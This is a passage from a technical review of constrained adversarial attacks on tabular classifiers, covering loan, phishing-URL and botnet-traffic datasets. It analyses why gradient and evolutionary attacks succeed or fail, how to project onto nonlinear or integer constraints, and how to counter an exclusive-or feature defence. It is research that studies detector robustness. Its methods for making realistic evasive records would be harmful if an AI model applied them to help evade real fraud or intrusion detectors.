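Repair at every step can help in at least two ways. The attack computes its next gradient at a consistent record, and it selects its best record after the derived features have their final values. An attack that repairs only at the end may select a record that fools the model only because its instalment is wrong. To separate the two effects, one could continue from the unrepaired point at each step but score a repaired copy. If this recovered most of the 11.9 points, the selection of the best record would matter more than the gradient.

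### Two sets of results for C-PGD

The 2024 paper reports that CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 points more than C-PGD. That gap occurs on the URL dataset against TabTransformer, where robust accuracy is 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Repair at every step cannot explain the gap, because CAPGD also reaches 10.9% without it.

CAPGD's other improvements may not explain it either. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues reported much better results for C-PGD with the same datasets, distance limit and number of iterations. All figures are robust accuracy in percent.

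| Dataset | Network | C-PGD 2023 | C-PGD 2024 | CAPGD 2023 | CAPGD 2024 | MoEvA2 2023 | MoEvA2 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | RLN | 1.9 | 68.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 58.4 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 27.1 | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| LCLD | VIME | 13.7 | 67.0 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 26.9 | 24.1 |
| URL | RLN | 21.7 | 92.8 | 26.6 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 21.8 | 91.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
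| URL | VIME | 54.7 | 90.7 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

In 2023, C-PGD beat CAPGD in four of these six cases. In 2024, it fooled no LCLD network. The URL networks were almost certainly the same in both years, because their accuracy before the attack and under MoEvA2 agrees to the first decimal. The LCLD networks or data changed slightly, but not nearly enough to explain a jump from 1.9% to 68.3%. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from how the researchers ran C-PGD.

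The step size is the likeliest cause. Both papers print the same schedule, which with ten iterations divides the step by ten every time. If each gradient has length 1, as the preprint specifies, the steps add up to

$$0.05 + 0.005 + 0.0005 + \dots \approx 0.056,$$

or about 11% of $\varepsilon$. An attack confined to such a small distance would do little, which fits the 2024 figures. It does not fit the 2023 figures. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA, which combines CAPGD and MoEvA2, with a limit of 0.25. On URL, it left RLN at 36.5%, TabTransformer at 31.5% and VIME at 69.7%. The C-PGD of 2023 did better than this against all three, so it almost certainly moved records much farther than 0.056. It probably did not use the printed schedule.

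Differences in repair are a less likely cause. Both papers' equations for C-PGD apply a repair at every iteration, although the 2024 text also says that C-PGD does not check the constraints between iterations. On URL, where C-PGD's results changed by 36 to 71 points, there is nothing to recompute.

CAPGD itself also changed between the two years, and its result for RLN on LCLD fell from 26.5% to 0.2%. The 2023 experiments used one start and the 2024 version used two, but removing either start in the 2024 ablation raised the result only to 1.4% or 1.6%. Removing repair from the iterations raised it to 5.3%. No single component accounts for the improvement, so comparisons between versions of these attacks are weak evidence about repair.

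### Why gradient attacks fail on CTU-13

On CTU-13, CAPGD and C-PGD failed against all five networks in 2024, and both also failed against the three networks in the preprint. MoEvA2, with its standard 100 generations, cut accuracy to 0.0% on TabNet, 40.8% on VIME and 94.0% on RLN. When Simonetto and colleagues gave the MoEvA2 stage of CAA 1,000 generations, accuracy fell to 0.2% on VIME and 0.0% on RLN. Almost every botnet record therefore has a valid adversarial version for each of these three networks, but the gradient attacks do not find it.

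TabTransformer and STG, by contrast, stayed at 95.1% and 95.3% even after 1,000 generations, so it is unclear whether the gradient attack missed anything on these two models.

To see which of the 360 rules hinder the attack, Simonetto and colleagues divided them into four groups. One rule, which involves 90 features, requires two sums of sent packets to be equal. A second does the same for received packets. Another 34 rules cap the bytes per packet at 1,500. The remaining 324 are inequalities between statistics such as the minimum, maximum and sum for each port. The next table gives robust accuracy against CAPGD when the attack had to satisfy only some of the rules. The researchers drew these subsets at random and averaged the results over five draws.

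| Rules in force | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Sent-packet equality only | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Received-packet equality only | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| 34 byte limits only | 75.3 | 95.3 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| 10% of the 324 inequalities | 85.2 | 95.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 11.3 |
| 25% of the 324 inequalities | 93.4 | 95.3 | 59.9 | 95.3 | 37.8 |
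| 50% of the 324 inequalities | 94.9 | 95.3 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| All 324 inequalities | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |

CAPGD's repair skips all 360 rules because even the two equalities have a sum on the left-hand side instead of a single feature. The attack therefore relies entirely on penalties.

A single equality is enough to stop the attack. This is evidence against conflict between penalty gradients being the only explanation, because one rule has only one penalty. The penalty can still conflict with the model's loss, but the more basic problem is precision. An ordinary gradient step changes many of the 90 features and breaks the equality. The penalty then pushes the sums back together, but a step of fixed length will almost never make them exactly equal. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, CAPGD's steps start at a size of 1 and cannot fall below about 0.03 in ten iterations. An inequality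 is easier to satisfy because the attack only has to end up on the right side of it.

MoEvA2 has no such difficulty with the equality. With the sent-packet rule alone, CAA brought TabNet to 0.0% and VIME to 2.8%, and MoEvA2 produced all of those successes because CAPGD had none. For VIME, the 324 inequalities hindered the search more than the equality did, and removing them from the full set lowered CAA's result from 40.8% to 2.4%.

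Conflicting penalties may still matter for the inequalities. As the number of inequalities grew from about 32 to 324, CAPGD's robust accuracy rose from 11.3% to 95.1% against VIME and from 43.0% to 95.3% against TabNet. Adding rules creates more penalties that can conflict and more chances to break at least one rule, and the experiment does not separate these effects. A count of the broken rules at each iteration would help, because conflicting penalties should leave the same few rules broken across iterations.

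The number of steps is a weaker explanation. Under the byte limits alone, ten iterations were enough to fool VIME on every record. Simonetto and colleagues also raised CAPGD's iterations to 100 within CAA, and the results on CTU-13 did not change for any network. However, MoEvA2 already succeeds on every TabNet record, so it would hide any improvement in CAPGD there, and it could hide part of an improvement on VIME. Raising the distance limit to $\varepsilon = 5$ did not make the attack effective either, as CAA still left STG with 95.3% accuracy and RLN with 94.0%.

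STG stayed at 95.3% in every row of the table, even with only a few dozen rules in force, so invalid records are unlikely to be the main reason the attack failed there. STG may really be robust on these data, or its gradients may not point towards the inputs it misclassifies.

For the other networks, the missing repair is the best-supported explanation. A simple test is to rewrite the sent-packet rule with one free packet count alone on the left, so that CAPGD's existing repair applies to it. The repair would then set that count to the value that satisfies the equality, which is a whole number if all the other counts are. This would not solve the full problem, because the new value could break a bound or one of the 324 inequalities, or take the record out of the ball. But a run with the equality as the only relation would show whether repair alone turns a complete failure into a success.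 FENCE also updates dependent traffic features directly and succeeded on CTU-13, though with a different network and distance limit.

### Tabular foundation models and TabularBench

Later experiments apply the same attack to more models, but never run it without repair. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two networks pre-trained on synthetic tables. Both classify a new record from labelled examples supplied with it, without further training. The attacker can see both the network and those examples. The experiments again use a limit of 0.5, with ten iterations and five seeds.

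| Dataset | Model | Before attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| WiDS | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

CAPGD works on these models, but the results show no consistent advantage on the dataset where repair is active. Against TabICL, CAPGD alone achieved 83% of CAA's total reduction in accuracy on both LCLD and WiDS, although repair made no difference on WiDS in the 2024 ablation. On URL it achieved only 18%. Something other than recomputation must explain the lower figure on URL, perhaps the quality of TabICL's gradients. The study leaves out CTU-13, the hardest case, because its 756 features exceed the 500 that the models can handle.

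The same study reran CAPGD on the five older networks. On LCLD, four results were within a point of the 2024 figures, but TabTransformer's was 36.9% instead of 27.1%. That 9.8-point difference is almost as large as the 11.2 points that repair contributed for this network in the ablation. Clean accuracy also differs slightly (70.2% and 69.5%), so the network or the data had probably changed. The TabTransformer result should therefore carry less weight than its narrow confidence interval suggests. The overall case for repair on LCLD is stronger because all five networks became harder to attack without it.

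TabularBench (Simonetto et al.) reports more than 200 evaluations, all with CAA, which runs MoEvA2 on every record where CAPGD fails. A weaker repair in CAPGD might therefore barely change the final score and mostly make the evaluation slower. TabularBench also finds that ignoring the constraints overestimates robustness. But an attack that ignores them drops both its penalties and its repair, so this finding does not show the effect of repair alone either.

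TabularBench's malware dataset has only seven relations, but each involves most of the 24,222 features, much like the sums in CTU-13. On this dataset, CAA lowered the accuracy of the five networks with ordinary training by at most 2 points. Rules that involve so many features may again be the obstacle, but the total number of features could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would take the same experiment as on CTU-13, enforcing one group of rules at a time.

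## Constraints that have no cheap projection

Projecting onto linear rules takes milliseconds, but many rules in tabular data are not linear. Rules that multiply features, require whole numbers or contain an "or" usually make the valid set non-convex, so the straight line between two valid records can pass through invalid ones. Finding the nearest valid record can then take time that grows exponentially with the number of rules. Finding a valid record that keeps most of the attack's changes, but may not be the nearest, is often much easier.

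The table compares the two tasks, where $k$ is the number of rules. Returning the original record would always be a valid repair, but it would undo the whole attack, so the last column lists repairs that normally keep part of the change.

| Constraint | Exact $L_2$ projection | Cheaper valid repair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules, including ratio bounds with a positive denominator | Convex quadratic program, polynomial time | Clip in order, or recompute a total |
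| One product, or one sum of products | One root of a polynomial | Recompute one feature |
| Several products that share features | NP-hard in general | Recompute in dependency order |
| Whole numbers in a single sum | Adjust one unit at a time | Round, then recompute the total |
| Whole numbers in general linear rules | NP-hard | Round, then recompute, if the results are whole |
| If-then rules between counts, with no other relations | Minimum cut, polynomial time | Raise the missing count to 1 |
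| General "or" rules over linear inequalities | NP-hard, up to $2^k$ quadratic programs for two-way rules | Keep the alternatives that the original satisfies |
| Exclusive-or features built from $m$ others | Up to $2^m$ cases | Recompute |
| Minimum, maximum and total of a set of events | One small quadratic program per possible number of events | Change the events and recompute |

### Where the difficulty comes from

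Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1979 that convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Richard Karp's 1972 list of hard problems includes subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target.

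An exact projection onto whole-number rules can solve subset sum, even when a valid record is already known. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 9 and the target 14. Let $b_1, \dots, b_4$ and $s$ be features that can only be 0 or 1, with the rule

$$3b_1 + 5b_2 + 6b_3 + 9b_4 + 14s = 14 .$$

The original record has $s = 1$ and every $b_i = 0$. Suppose the attack moves to $s = 0$ and every $b_i = 0.5$. Each $b_i$ is equally far from 0 and 1, so all choices of the $b_i$ add the same distance. Setting $s$ back to 1 adds more, so the nearest valid record has $s = 0$ exactly when some of the four numbers add up to 14, as 5 and 9 do here. The same construction works for any list of positive numbers, so the projection is at least as hard as subset sum.

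Products and "or" rules can express the same constraint. The equation $b \cdot b = b$ forces $b$ to be 0 or 1, and so does the rule $(b \le 0) \vee (b \ge 1)$ for a feature bounded between 0 and 1. Sartaj Sahni showed in 1974 that quadratic programs with a non-convex objective are NP-hard too. A projection minimizes a squared distance, which is always convex, so all the difficulty comes from the constraints.

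NP-hardness describes the worst case. When the numbers are small and whole, an algorithm can solve subset sum by listing the totals they can reach, which takes a table of 15 entries for a target of 14. Many rules in real tables also have a special structure that makes them easy to handle.

### Ratios and products

A ratio bound, such as the cap on bytes per packet, becomes linear when both sides are multiplied by the denominator, but only if the denominator is positive. If a rule limits debt divided by net income, multiplying by a negative income reverses the inequality. The valid set then has two linear pieces, one for each sign of income, and the attack can project onto each and keep the nearer result.

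An equality such as "average times count equals total" is a product if all three features can change. Bauschke, Lal and Wang (2022), in *Projecting onto rectangular hyperbolic paraboloids in Hilbert space*, worked out the exact projection. For the rule $xy = z$ and the point $(x_0, y_0, z_0)$, setting the derivatives of the squared distance to zero with a multiplier $\lambda$ gives

$$x = \frac{x_0 - \lambda y_0}{1 - \lambda^2}, \qquad y = \frac{y_0 - \lambda x_0}{1 - \lambda^2}, \qquad z = z_0 + \lambda .$$

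Substituting these into $xy = z$ leaves a fifth-degree equation in $\lambda$. Unless $x_0 = \pm y_0$, the equation has exactly one root between −1 and 1. Bisection finds this root, which gives the nearest point.

Suppose a record has 2 connections with an average of 3 packets, and the attack raises the total from 6 to 7. The root is $\lambda = -0.065$, and the projection is $(2.21, 3.14, 6.93)$, a move of 0.26. Recomputing the total would move the record by 1 and cancel the attack's step. But the projection isn't a valid record, because the number of connections must be whole. If the total must also be whole, recomputing the average gives the nearest valid record, $(2, 3.5, 7)$.

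Scaling the features only changes a constant in the rule, and the published formula allows for one. Bounds need an additional check because the formula does not account for them. If one of the two factors reaches a bound, the rule becomes linear in the remaining features.

If the total is frozen, the product has to equal a constant. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* (Bauschke, Lal and Wang, 2021) derives an equation of degree four for this case, again with one relevant root unless $x_0 = \pm y_0$, when there can be two nearest points. For the rule $xy = 1$ and the point $(3, 3)$, the points $(2.62, 0.38)$ and $(0.38, 2.62)$ are both 2.65 away, closer than $(1, 1)$ at 2.83. A tiny change in the starting point makes the projection jump from one to the other. The paper also proves that, near the valid set, the nearest point is unique and changes gradually,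 so an attack with short steps should rarely meet such a jump.

Both results hold for vectors as well as single numbers, so they cover a rule such as "the invoice total is the sum of price times quantity over all items", however many items there are. The projection still requires finding only one root. There is no such shortcut when several product rules share features.

The instalment formula in LCLD contains a power, but the rate is frozen and the term can only be 36 or 60 months, so the instalment is linear in the loan amount for each term. At a monthly rate of 1%, it is 3.32% of the loan over 36 months and 2.22% over 60. An exact projection for this formula therefore has to compare only two linear projections.

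For nonlinear rules in general, an attack can reduce the violation gradually and accept a small remainder. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* does this with a method borrowed from diffusion models and tests it on LCLD. Its outputs fooled the network about as often as those of existing constrained attacks and came much closer to satisfying the rules. In the same test, CAPGD lowered robust accuracy further than plain PGD did (to 30.8% versus 46.6%), but its total squared violation was also larger (157.8 versus 29.9). This is surprising because CAPGD recomputes the instalment, and its repair may not have covered the rules in the test. A loan with a slightly wrong instalment is still invalid, and the experiment reports the size of the violation but not the share of valid records.

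### Whole numbers in sums

Rounding each feature separately usually breaks a sum constraint. Suppose $a + b = c$ and the attack produces $(2.6, 3.7, 5.8)$. Rounding gives $(3, 4, 6)$, where $a + b$ exceeds $c$ by 1. The attack can correct this by lowering $a$, lowering $b$ or raising $c$ by 1, which adds 0.20, 0.40 or 1.40 to the squared distance from the unrounded point. It therefore lowers $a$ and gets $(2, 4, 6)$, at a distance of 0.70. Recomputing $c$ after rounding would give $(3, 4, 7)$, at a distance of 1.30.

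For a single sum constraint, the attack can find the exact projection by rounding every feature and then repeatedly making the one-unit change that adds the least distance from the original point, until the two sides of the constraint are equal. It skips features that have reached a bound. Each further unit of change to a feature adds more distance than the last, so the next unit that adds the least is always part of a closest solution.

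CTU-13's rule that two sums of sent packets must be equal was enough on its own to stop CAPGD, yet projecting onto it exactly takes little compute, even in whole numbers. The full set of 360 rules is harder to project onto because the byte limits multiply packet counts by 1,500 and many rules share features. A general integer solver could still handle many such records, but it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly.

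### If-then rules

The seven if-then rules that Simonetto and colleagues wrote for the URL data in 2021 all have the form "if $a > 0$, then $b > 0$". In the rule for "http", $a$ counts its occurrences and $b$ counts slashes. Suppose an attack produces $(2, 0)$, meaning two occurrences of "http" and no slash. Removing both occurrences gives $(0, 0)$, at a distance of 2, while adding a slash gives $(2, 1)$, at a distance of 1. Both points satisfy the rule, and the projection is $(2, 1)$ because it is nearer. From $(1, 0)$, both repairs are at a distance of 1, so the projection is not unique.

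Scaling the features can change which point is nearest. If "http" occurs up to 10 times in the data and slashes up to 4 times, then on a scale from 0 to 1, removing both occurrences of "http" moves the point by 0.2 and adding a slash moves it by 0.25, so the nearest point is $(0, 0)$.

How a user writes the rule also affects attacks that rely on penalties. In the 2021 framework, the penalty for an "or" is the smallest of the penalties for its parts, and the penalty for $\text{slash} > 0$ at zero slashes is a tiny constant $\tau$. The penalty at $(2, 0)$ is therefore $\tau$, and it vanishes once the slash count rises slightly above 0. Rounding then returns the count to 0, which breaks the rule again. Writing $\text{slash} \ge 1$ instead gives a penalty of 1, which vanishes only when the count reaches 1.

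Each if-then rule can hold in two ways, with $a$ zero or with $b$ positive, so $k$ rules can give $2^k$ combinations. Each combination replaces the if-then rules with simple bounds and leaves an ordinary linear projection, if fractional values are allowed. An exact method can solve the projection for every combination and keep the nearest result.

The seven URL rules produce at most 128 cases per projection. Attacking the 2021 study's 1,129 phishing addresses with ten steps from each of two starting points would require 22,580 projections, or up to about 2.9 million linear projections. At the speeds that Grontas and colleagues measured on problems with 100 variables, the standard solver OSQP would take about half an hour if it reused earlier calculations, and their method Πnet would take less than a minute. Thirty rules could produce more than a billion cases per projection.

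Most projections need far fewer cases. The attack can start by ignoring the if-then rules and projecting onto the linear ones. If the result breaks an if-then rule, the attack solves the two cases for that rule and continues in the same way, dropping any case that is already farther away than the best valid record found. The attack can also handle rules separately when they share no features, directly or through other rules, so seven such rules need 14 small calculations instead of 128.

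If there are no other relations between the features, the exponential count can be avoided. The only decision for each feature is then whether it is zero or positive. Each option adds a known amount to the objective, and each rule forbids one combination. Jean-Claude Picard showed in 1976 that a minimum-cut algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight, solves such problems in polynomial time.

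A valid repair is even simpler. The attack raises $b$ to 1 wherever a rule requires it. This may activate another rule, such as "if $b > 0$, then $c > 0$", but each rule needs at most one correction. If $b$ is frozen at zero, the attack sets $a$ to zero instead, along with any feature that requires $a$ to be positive.

### A layer for rules with "or"

Stoian and Giunchiglia's Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) can repair violations of any combination of linear inequalities, combined using "and", "or" and "not". It extends an earlier constraint layer for linear inequalities, which clips each feature to a single interval. Rules with "or" can leave several allowed intervals with gaps between them.

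If only one feature can change, the layer finds the exact projection. Suppose a feature must be from 1 to 3 or from 6 to 8. The layer moves a value of 4 down to 3 and a value of 5 up to 6. An attack that applies the layer at every step can therefore stall at the edge of a gap, as it does with rounding. From 3, it has to move at least 1.5 in one step to reach the other side.

With several features, a value that looks acceptable can leave no permitted value for a later feature. One of the paper's examples has three rules:

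$$x_5 \ge x_1, \qquad (x_5 \le x_2) \vee (x_5 \ge x_3), \qquad x_5 \le x_4 .$$

Before processing any records, the layer eliminates $x_5$ and derives two rules on the other features that are implied by the original rules, $x_1 \le x_4$ and $(x_1 \le x_2) \vee (x_3 \le x_4)$. The record $(4, 3, 6, 5, 4.6)$ breaks the second derived rule, because any $x_5$ from 4 to 5 falls in the gap between 3 and 6. The layer keeps the first three values, raises $x_4$ to 6 and then sets $x_5$ to 6, which moves the record by 1.72.

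The nearest valid record, which sets $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ all to 5.2, is only 1.02 away. The layer misses it because it never changes a feature it has already set. It guarantees only that each feature moves as little as possible, given the values already chosen, while ensuring that the later features can still satisfy the constraints. The order in which features are set can also determine which side of an "or" the layer satisfies. In the "http" example, setting the "http" count first keeps both occurrences and gives $(2, 1)$, whereas setting the slash count first keeps that count at zero and gives $(0, 0)$.

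As in the linear layer, elimination can produce a very large number of rules, but it runs only once per dataset. In tests on five datasets with 12 to 18 rules each, repair took little time. For URL data, it raised the average time to generate 1,000 records from 0.15 to 0.22 seconds. Repair removed every violation in all 25 combinations of generator and dataset.

Enforcing only linear rules still left invalid records. On URL, 22.8% of the records generated by WGAN broke at least one rule without a layer, compared with 8.9% with the linear layer and none with DRL. On LCLD, the share for another generator, GOGGLE, rose from 70.4% to 81.9% with the linear layer and fell to zero with DRL. The generator attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues published in 2024 used the linear layer, which cannot express the if-then rules in URL. DRL would be a natural replacement, but it treats every feature as a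 real number, so whole numbers and categories still need their own repair.

An attack can also avoid the elimination step. The original record satisfies at least one side of every "or", so the attack can choose one satisfied side per rule and enforce only those. If the chosen sides are linear, they define a convex set that contains the original record, and each step needs one linear projection instead of up to $2^k$. The attack cannot find adversarial records outside this set, but if it fails, it can run again with a different choice of sides.

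### Summary statistics of real events

Some features summarise events that are not in the table, such as the individual connections on a port in CTU-13. Chernikova and Oprea call a feature vector feasible only if some set of raw data produces all of its values. Checking that minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum is not enough to establish feasibility.

Suppose a port has 3 connections, with a minimum of 100 bytes, a maximum of 300 and a total of 450. The average is 150, so the usual check passes. But one connection has 100 bytes and another has 300, which leaves 50 for the third, less than the supposed minimum. In general, for $n \ge 2$ events with minimum $m$, maximum $M$ and total $T$, one event equals $m$, one equals $M$ and the rest lie between them. Such a set exists exactly when

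$$(n-1)\,m + M \;\le\; T \;\le\; m + (n-1)\,M .$$

In the example, the total must be between 500 and 700, but the usual check accepts anything from 300 to 900. For a fixed number of events $n$, the exact condition is linear. If the attack can change $n$, it can solve one small projection for each plausible value and keep the nearest result.

The condition can still accept records that the attacker cannot produce. Suppose the existing connections have 100, 200 and 300 bytes, and the attacker can only add one more. A record with 4 connections, a minimum of 100, a maximum of 350 and a total of 1,000 satisfies the inequalities. But the new connection would need 400 bytes to reach that total, which would make the maximum 400. Other limits on the events can make the problem NP-hard. If every payment has to match a price on a list and the attacker can use each price once, deciding whether a given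 total is possible is again the subset sum problem.

Changing the events and recomputing the statistics avoids these problems. FENCE comes close to this by adding a fixed number of connections to a port and dividing the extra bytes equally among them to update the minimum and maximum. The equal split is quick to compute but leaves out many possible records. With three new connections, FENCE can raise the maximum to 700 bytes only by adding 2,100 bytes in total, while connections of 700, 100 and 100 bytes would add 900. An attack could instead treat the size of each new connection as a separate variable and recompute the statistics from those sizes.

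### Exclusive-or features as a defence

The binary features that Simonetto and colleagues added as a defence in 2021 are exclusive-or features. Each one combines two important features that the attacker can change:

$$f_e = (\bar f_1 \le x_1) \oplus (\bar f_2 \le x_2)$$

Here $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ are the two features' training averages, and the exclusive-or $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the comparisons is true.

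Recomputing $f_e$ takes two comparisons, but $f_e$ has zero slope except where a feature crosses its average, where it jumps. Suppose both averages are 0.5, the record has $x_1 = 0.45$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and the loss is $x_1 - 3f_e$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 1, so the attack raises $x_1$. At 0.55, $f_e$ becomes 1 and the loss falls from 0.45 to −2.45. If the loss were $x_1 + 3f_e$, the same step would raise it to 3.55. The gradient before the step is the same in both cases, so a repair that is quick to compute does not make the optimisation easy.

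The defence stopped C-PGD completely on the LCLD network. The next table gives MoEvA2's success rates in percent and compares the defence with adversarial retraining, which adds successful attacks to the training data.

| Model | Dataset | No defence | Exclusive-or features | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 97.48 | 80.43 | 85.20 |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
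| Random forest | LCLD | 41.51 | 19.73 | 3.90 |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 5.41 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
| Random forest | Malware | 39.30 | 28.52 | 37.69 |
| Random forest | URL | 31.89 | 20.99 | 22.14 |

MoEvA2 does not use gradients, so missing gradients cannot explain why it became weaker in five of the six cases. The distance limit may partly explain it. The paper's formula for choosing pairs appears to select 5 features and all 10 of their pairs for LCLD, and 19 features and all 171 of their pairs for CTU-13. If one selected feature crosses its average, 4 of the new features flip in LCLD, which moves the record by 2, and 18 flip in CTU-13, which moves it by $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$. Both moves exceed the limits, which were 0.2 for LCLD and 4 for CTU-13. If the distance counted the new features, they would therefore act as frozen features that give the model reliable information about the original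 record.

If so, an attack can counter the defence simply by freezing the new columns and clipping each chosen feature to the side of its average where it started. Every exclusive-or rule then holds, and the gradient is reliable for the remaining movement. For the CTU-13 network, MoEvA2's result of zero could mean that no adversarial records remain within the limit or that the search could not satisfy 171 new rules. An attack with clipping could help distinguish these explanations.

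No published experiment appears to test this defence with an attack that is known to recompute the new features at every step. The formula for C-PGD includes a repair for rules of this kind, yet Simonetto and colleagues say the attack failed because it could not satisfy the added constraints. The repair may have left out the new features, or the projection onto the ball may have undone it. CAPGD is the obvious candidate for such a test because the repair that Simonetto and colleagues gave it in 2024 covers these features. But CAPGD recomputes them after it projects, so if only one chosen feature crossed its average, the record would end up too far from the original. CAPGD would probably need the same clipping to succeed.

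## Solver-based projection and constraints mined from data

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried to repair PGD's outputs with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Gurobi searched for a valid record close to each output and inside the perturbation ball. It found one for 100% of the CTU-13 records and 2.43% of the LCLD loans, but the model misclassified none of them. Simonetto and colleagues concluded that an attack must handle constraints while it runs, and developed C-PGD. Later experiments show that a solver can repair outputs after the attack if they need little correction.

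### What a solver receives and returns

Gurobi is a mathematical-programming solver. It takes a list of features with their types and bounds, the equations and inequalities they must satisfy, and an objective to minimise, such as the distance from the attacked record. If it finishes, it returns the nearest valid record (up to a small numerical tolerance) or reports that none exists. If it runs out of time, it returns the best record it has found, if any.

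A satisfiability solver searches for any solution, not necessarily the best one. Z3, a widely used example, accepts logical rules that contain arithmetic. It returns one set of values that satisfies all the rules, proves that no such values exist, or stops without an answer. The user must add any distance limit as another rule.

In the earlier record with 12 open accounts and a total of 10, if each number may change by at most 1, the only solution is 11 open accounts and a total of 11. If each may change by up to 3, the solver could return 10 and 10, or 9 and 13, because it does not minimize the size of the correction.

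### Why the repaired records stopped fooling the model

Gurobi failed on most LCLD loans even though a valid record was in reach, since the original loan is valid and lies at the centre of the ball. The most likely cause is LCLD's seven nonlinear rules. CTU-13's rules can all be written in linear form, which makes the problem much easier for Gurobi.

The problem on CTU-13 was different. MoEvA2 succeeded on every botnet record against the same network, so there were valid records that fooled the network. Gurobi returned other valid records because its task did not include fooling the network.

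For example, suppose the rule is $c = a + b$, the original record is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, and the model gives the wrong answer when $2c - a - b$ exceeds 0.65.

| Record | Values | Valid | Model's score | Distance from attacked record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ | Yes | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| After the attack | $(0.2, 0.1, 0.7)$ | No | 1.10 | 0 |
| Nearest valid record | $(0.333, 0.233, 0.567)$ | Yes | 0.57 | 0.231 |
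| Another valid record | $(0.4, 0.3, 0.7)$ | Yes | 0.70 | 0.283 |

The model misclassifies the last record, which is no farther from the original than the attacked record is. The solver does not choose it because another valid record is slightly closer to the attacked record. Much of the attack's gain came from breaking the rule, and the projection removes that part of the gain.

A solver could also include the classifier as a constraint. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that replace negative values with zero, and each of these units needs one yes-or-no variable. A network with five layers of 128 units needs up to 640 of these variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. A faster option is to approximate the model by its gradient at the attacked record and forbid corrections that would lower the approximated loss below the decision threshold. Ben-Tov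 and colleagues suggest, as future work, a projection that accounts for misclassification. Their system, CaFA, lets the solver change only a few features, to preserve the attack's progress.

### Denial constraints

CaFA mines its rules from the training data, so nobody has to write them down. It uses denial constraints, which state that certain comparisons between two records cannot all be true at once. For loans, one such rule could be

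$$\neg\,(\text{rate} = \text{rate}' \wedge \text{term} = \text{term}' \wedge \text{amount} > \text{amount}' \wedge \text{instalment} < \text{instalment}').$$

If two loans have the same rate and term, the larger one cannot have the smaller instalment. To check an attacked loan, CaFA uses a training record as the second loan. If that record is the loan of 10,000 at 1% over 36 months, any larger loan on the same terms must have an instalment of at least 332.14. A loan of 10,200 therefore fails the check with an instalment of 325 but passes with 333, although the correct figure is 338.79.

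Comparing a sample against more training records makes a rule stricter but gives the solver more conditions to satisfy. The bank marketing dataset in the CaFA experiments has about 39,000 training records, so checking 5,000 rules against every record would produce almost 200 million conditions. CaFA keeps one training record per rule, the one that makes the rule hold most often.

CaFA finds its rules with an existing algorithm, FastADC. Each rule may fail on up to 1% of the training data, so a few faulty records do not eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the rules by brevity, support in the data and failure rate.

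Mining time grows exponentially with the number of possible comparisons, so Ben-Tov and colleagues compare each feature only with the same feature in another record. The mined constraints therefore cannot directly express the rule that a web address has more characters than digits. They can only cover parts of this rule, using fixed numbers, for example that an address of fewer than 31 characters does not contain 30 or more digits.

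### Valiant's constraints

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) mined rules with an older algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a chosen form and deletes each rule that at least one training record breaks.

For two yes-or-no features $x_1$ and $x_2$, the possible rules are $x_1 \vee x_2$, $x_1 \vee \neg x_2$, $\neg x_1 \vee x_2$ and $\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2$. A record with both features false violates the first rule and so eliminates it, and a record with both true eliminates the last. The two remaining rules together require the features to be equal.

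When features have more than two values, the rules can take more than one form. In their experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues used rules that each name one value per feature and require a record to match at least one of them. They chose this form because it rules out as few records as possible, which gives the attacker the most freedom.

The algorithm can also miss simple restrictions. In one of the paper's examples, the network service SSH runs only over the protocol TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. Six simple rules are possible, such as "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS". At least one of the four valid combinations violates each rule, so the algorithm discards all six and would accept SSH over UDP. Learning the correct restriction requires rules that name sets of values, such as "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP", and the number of these grows much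 faster.

Even the simple form is practical only for small tables, because the number of rules is the product of the number of values each feature can take. If each of LCLD's 28 features had four values, there would be about $7 \times 10^{16}$ rules. At the speed Sheatsley and colleagues measured, checking them all against 1.2 million loans would take about 300 million years. They used 10 features for phishing and cut NSL-KDD, a network intrusion dataset, from 41 features to 11. The cut to NSL-KDD lowered model accuracy from 77% to 70%.

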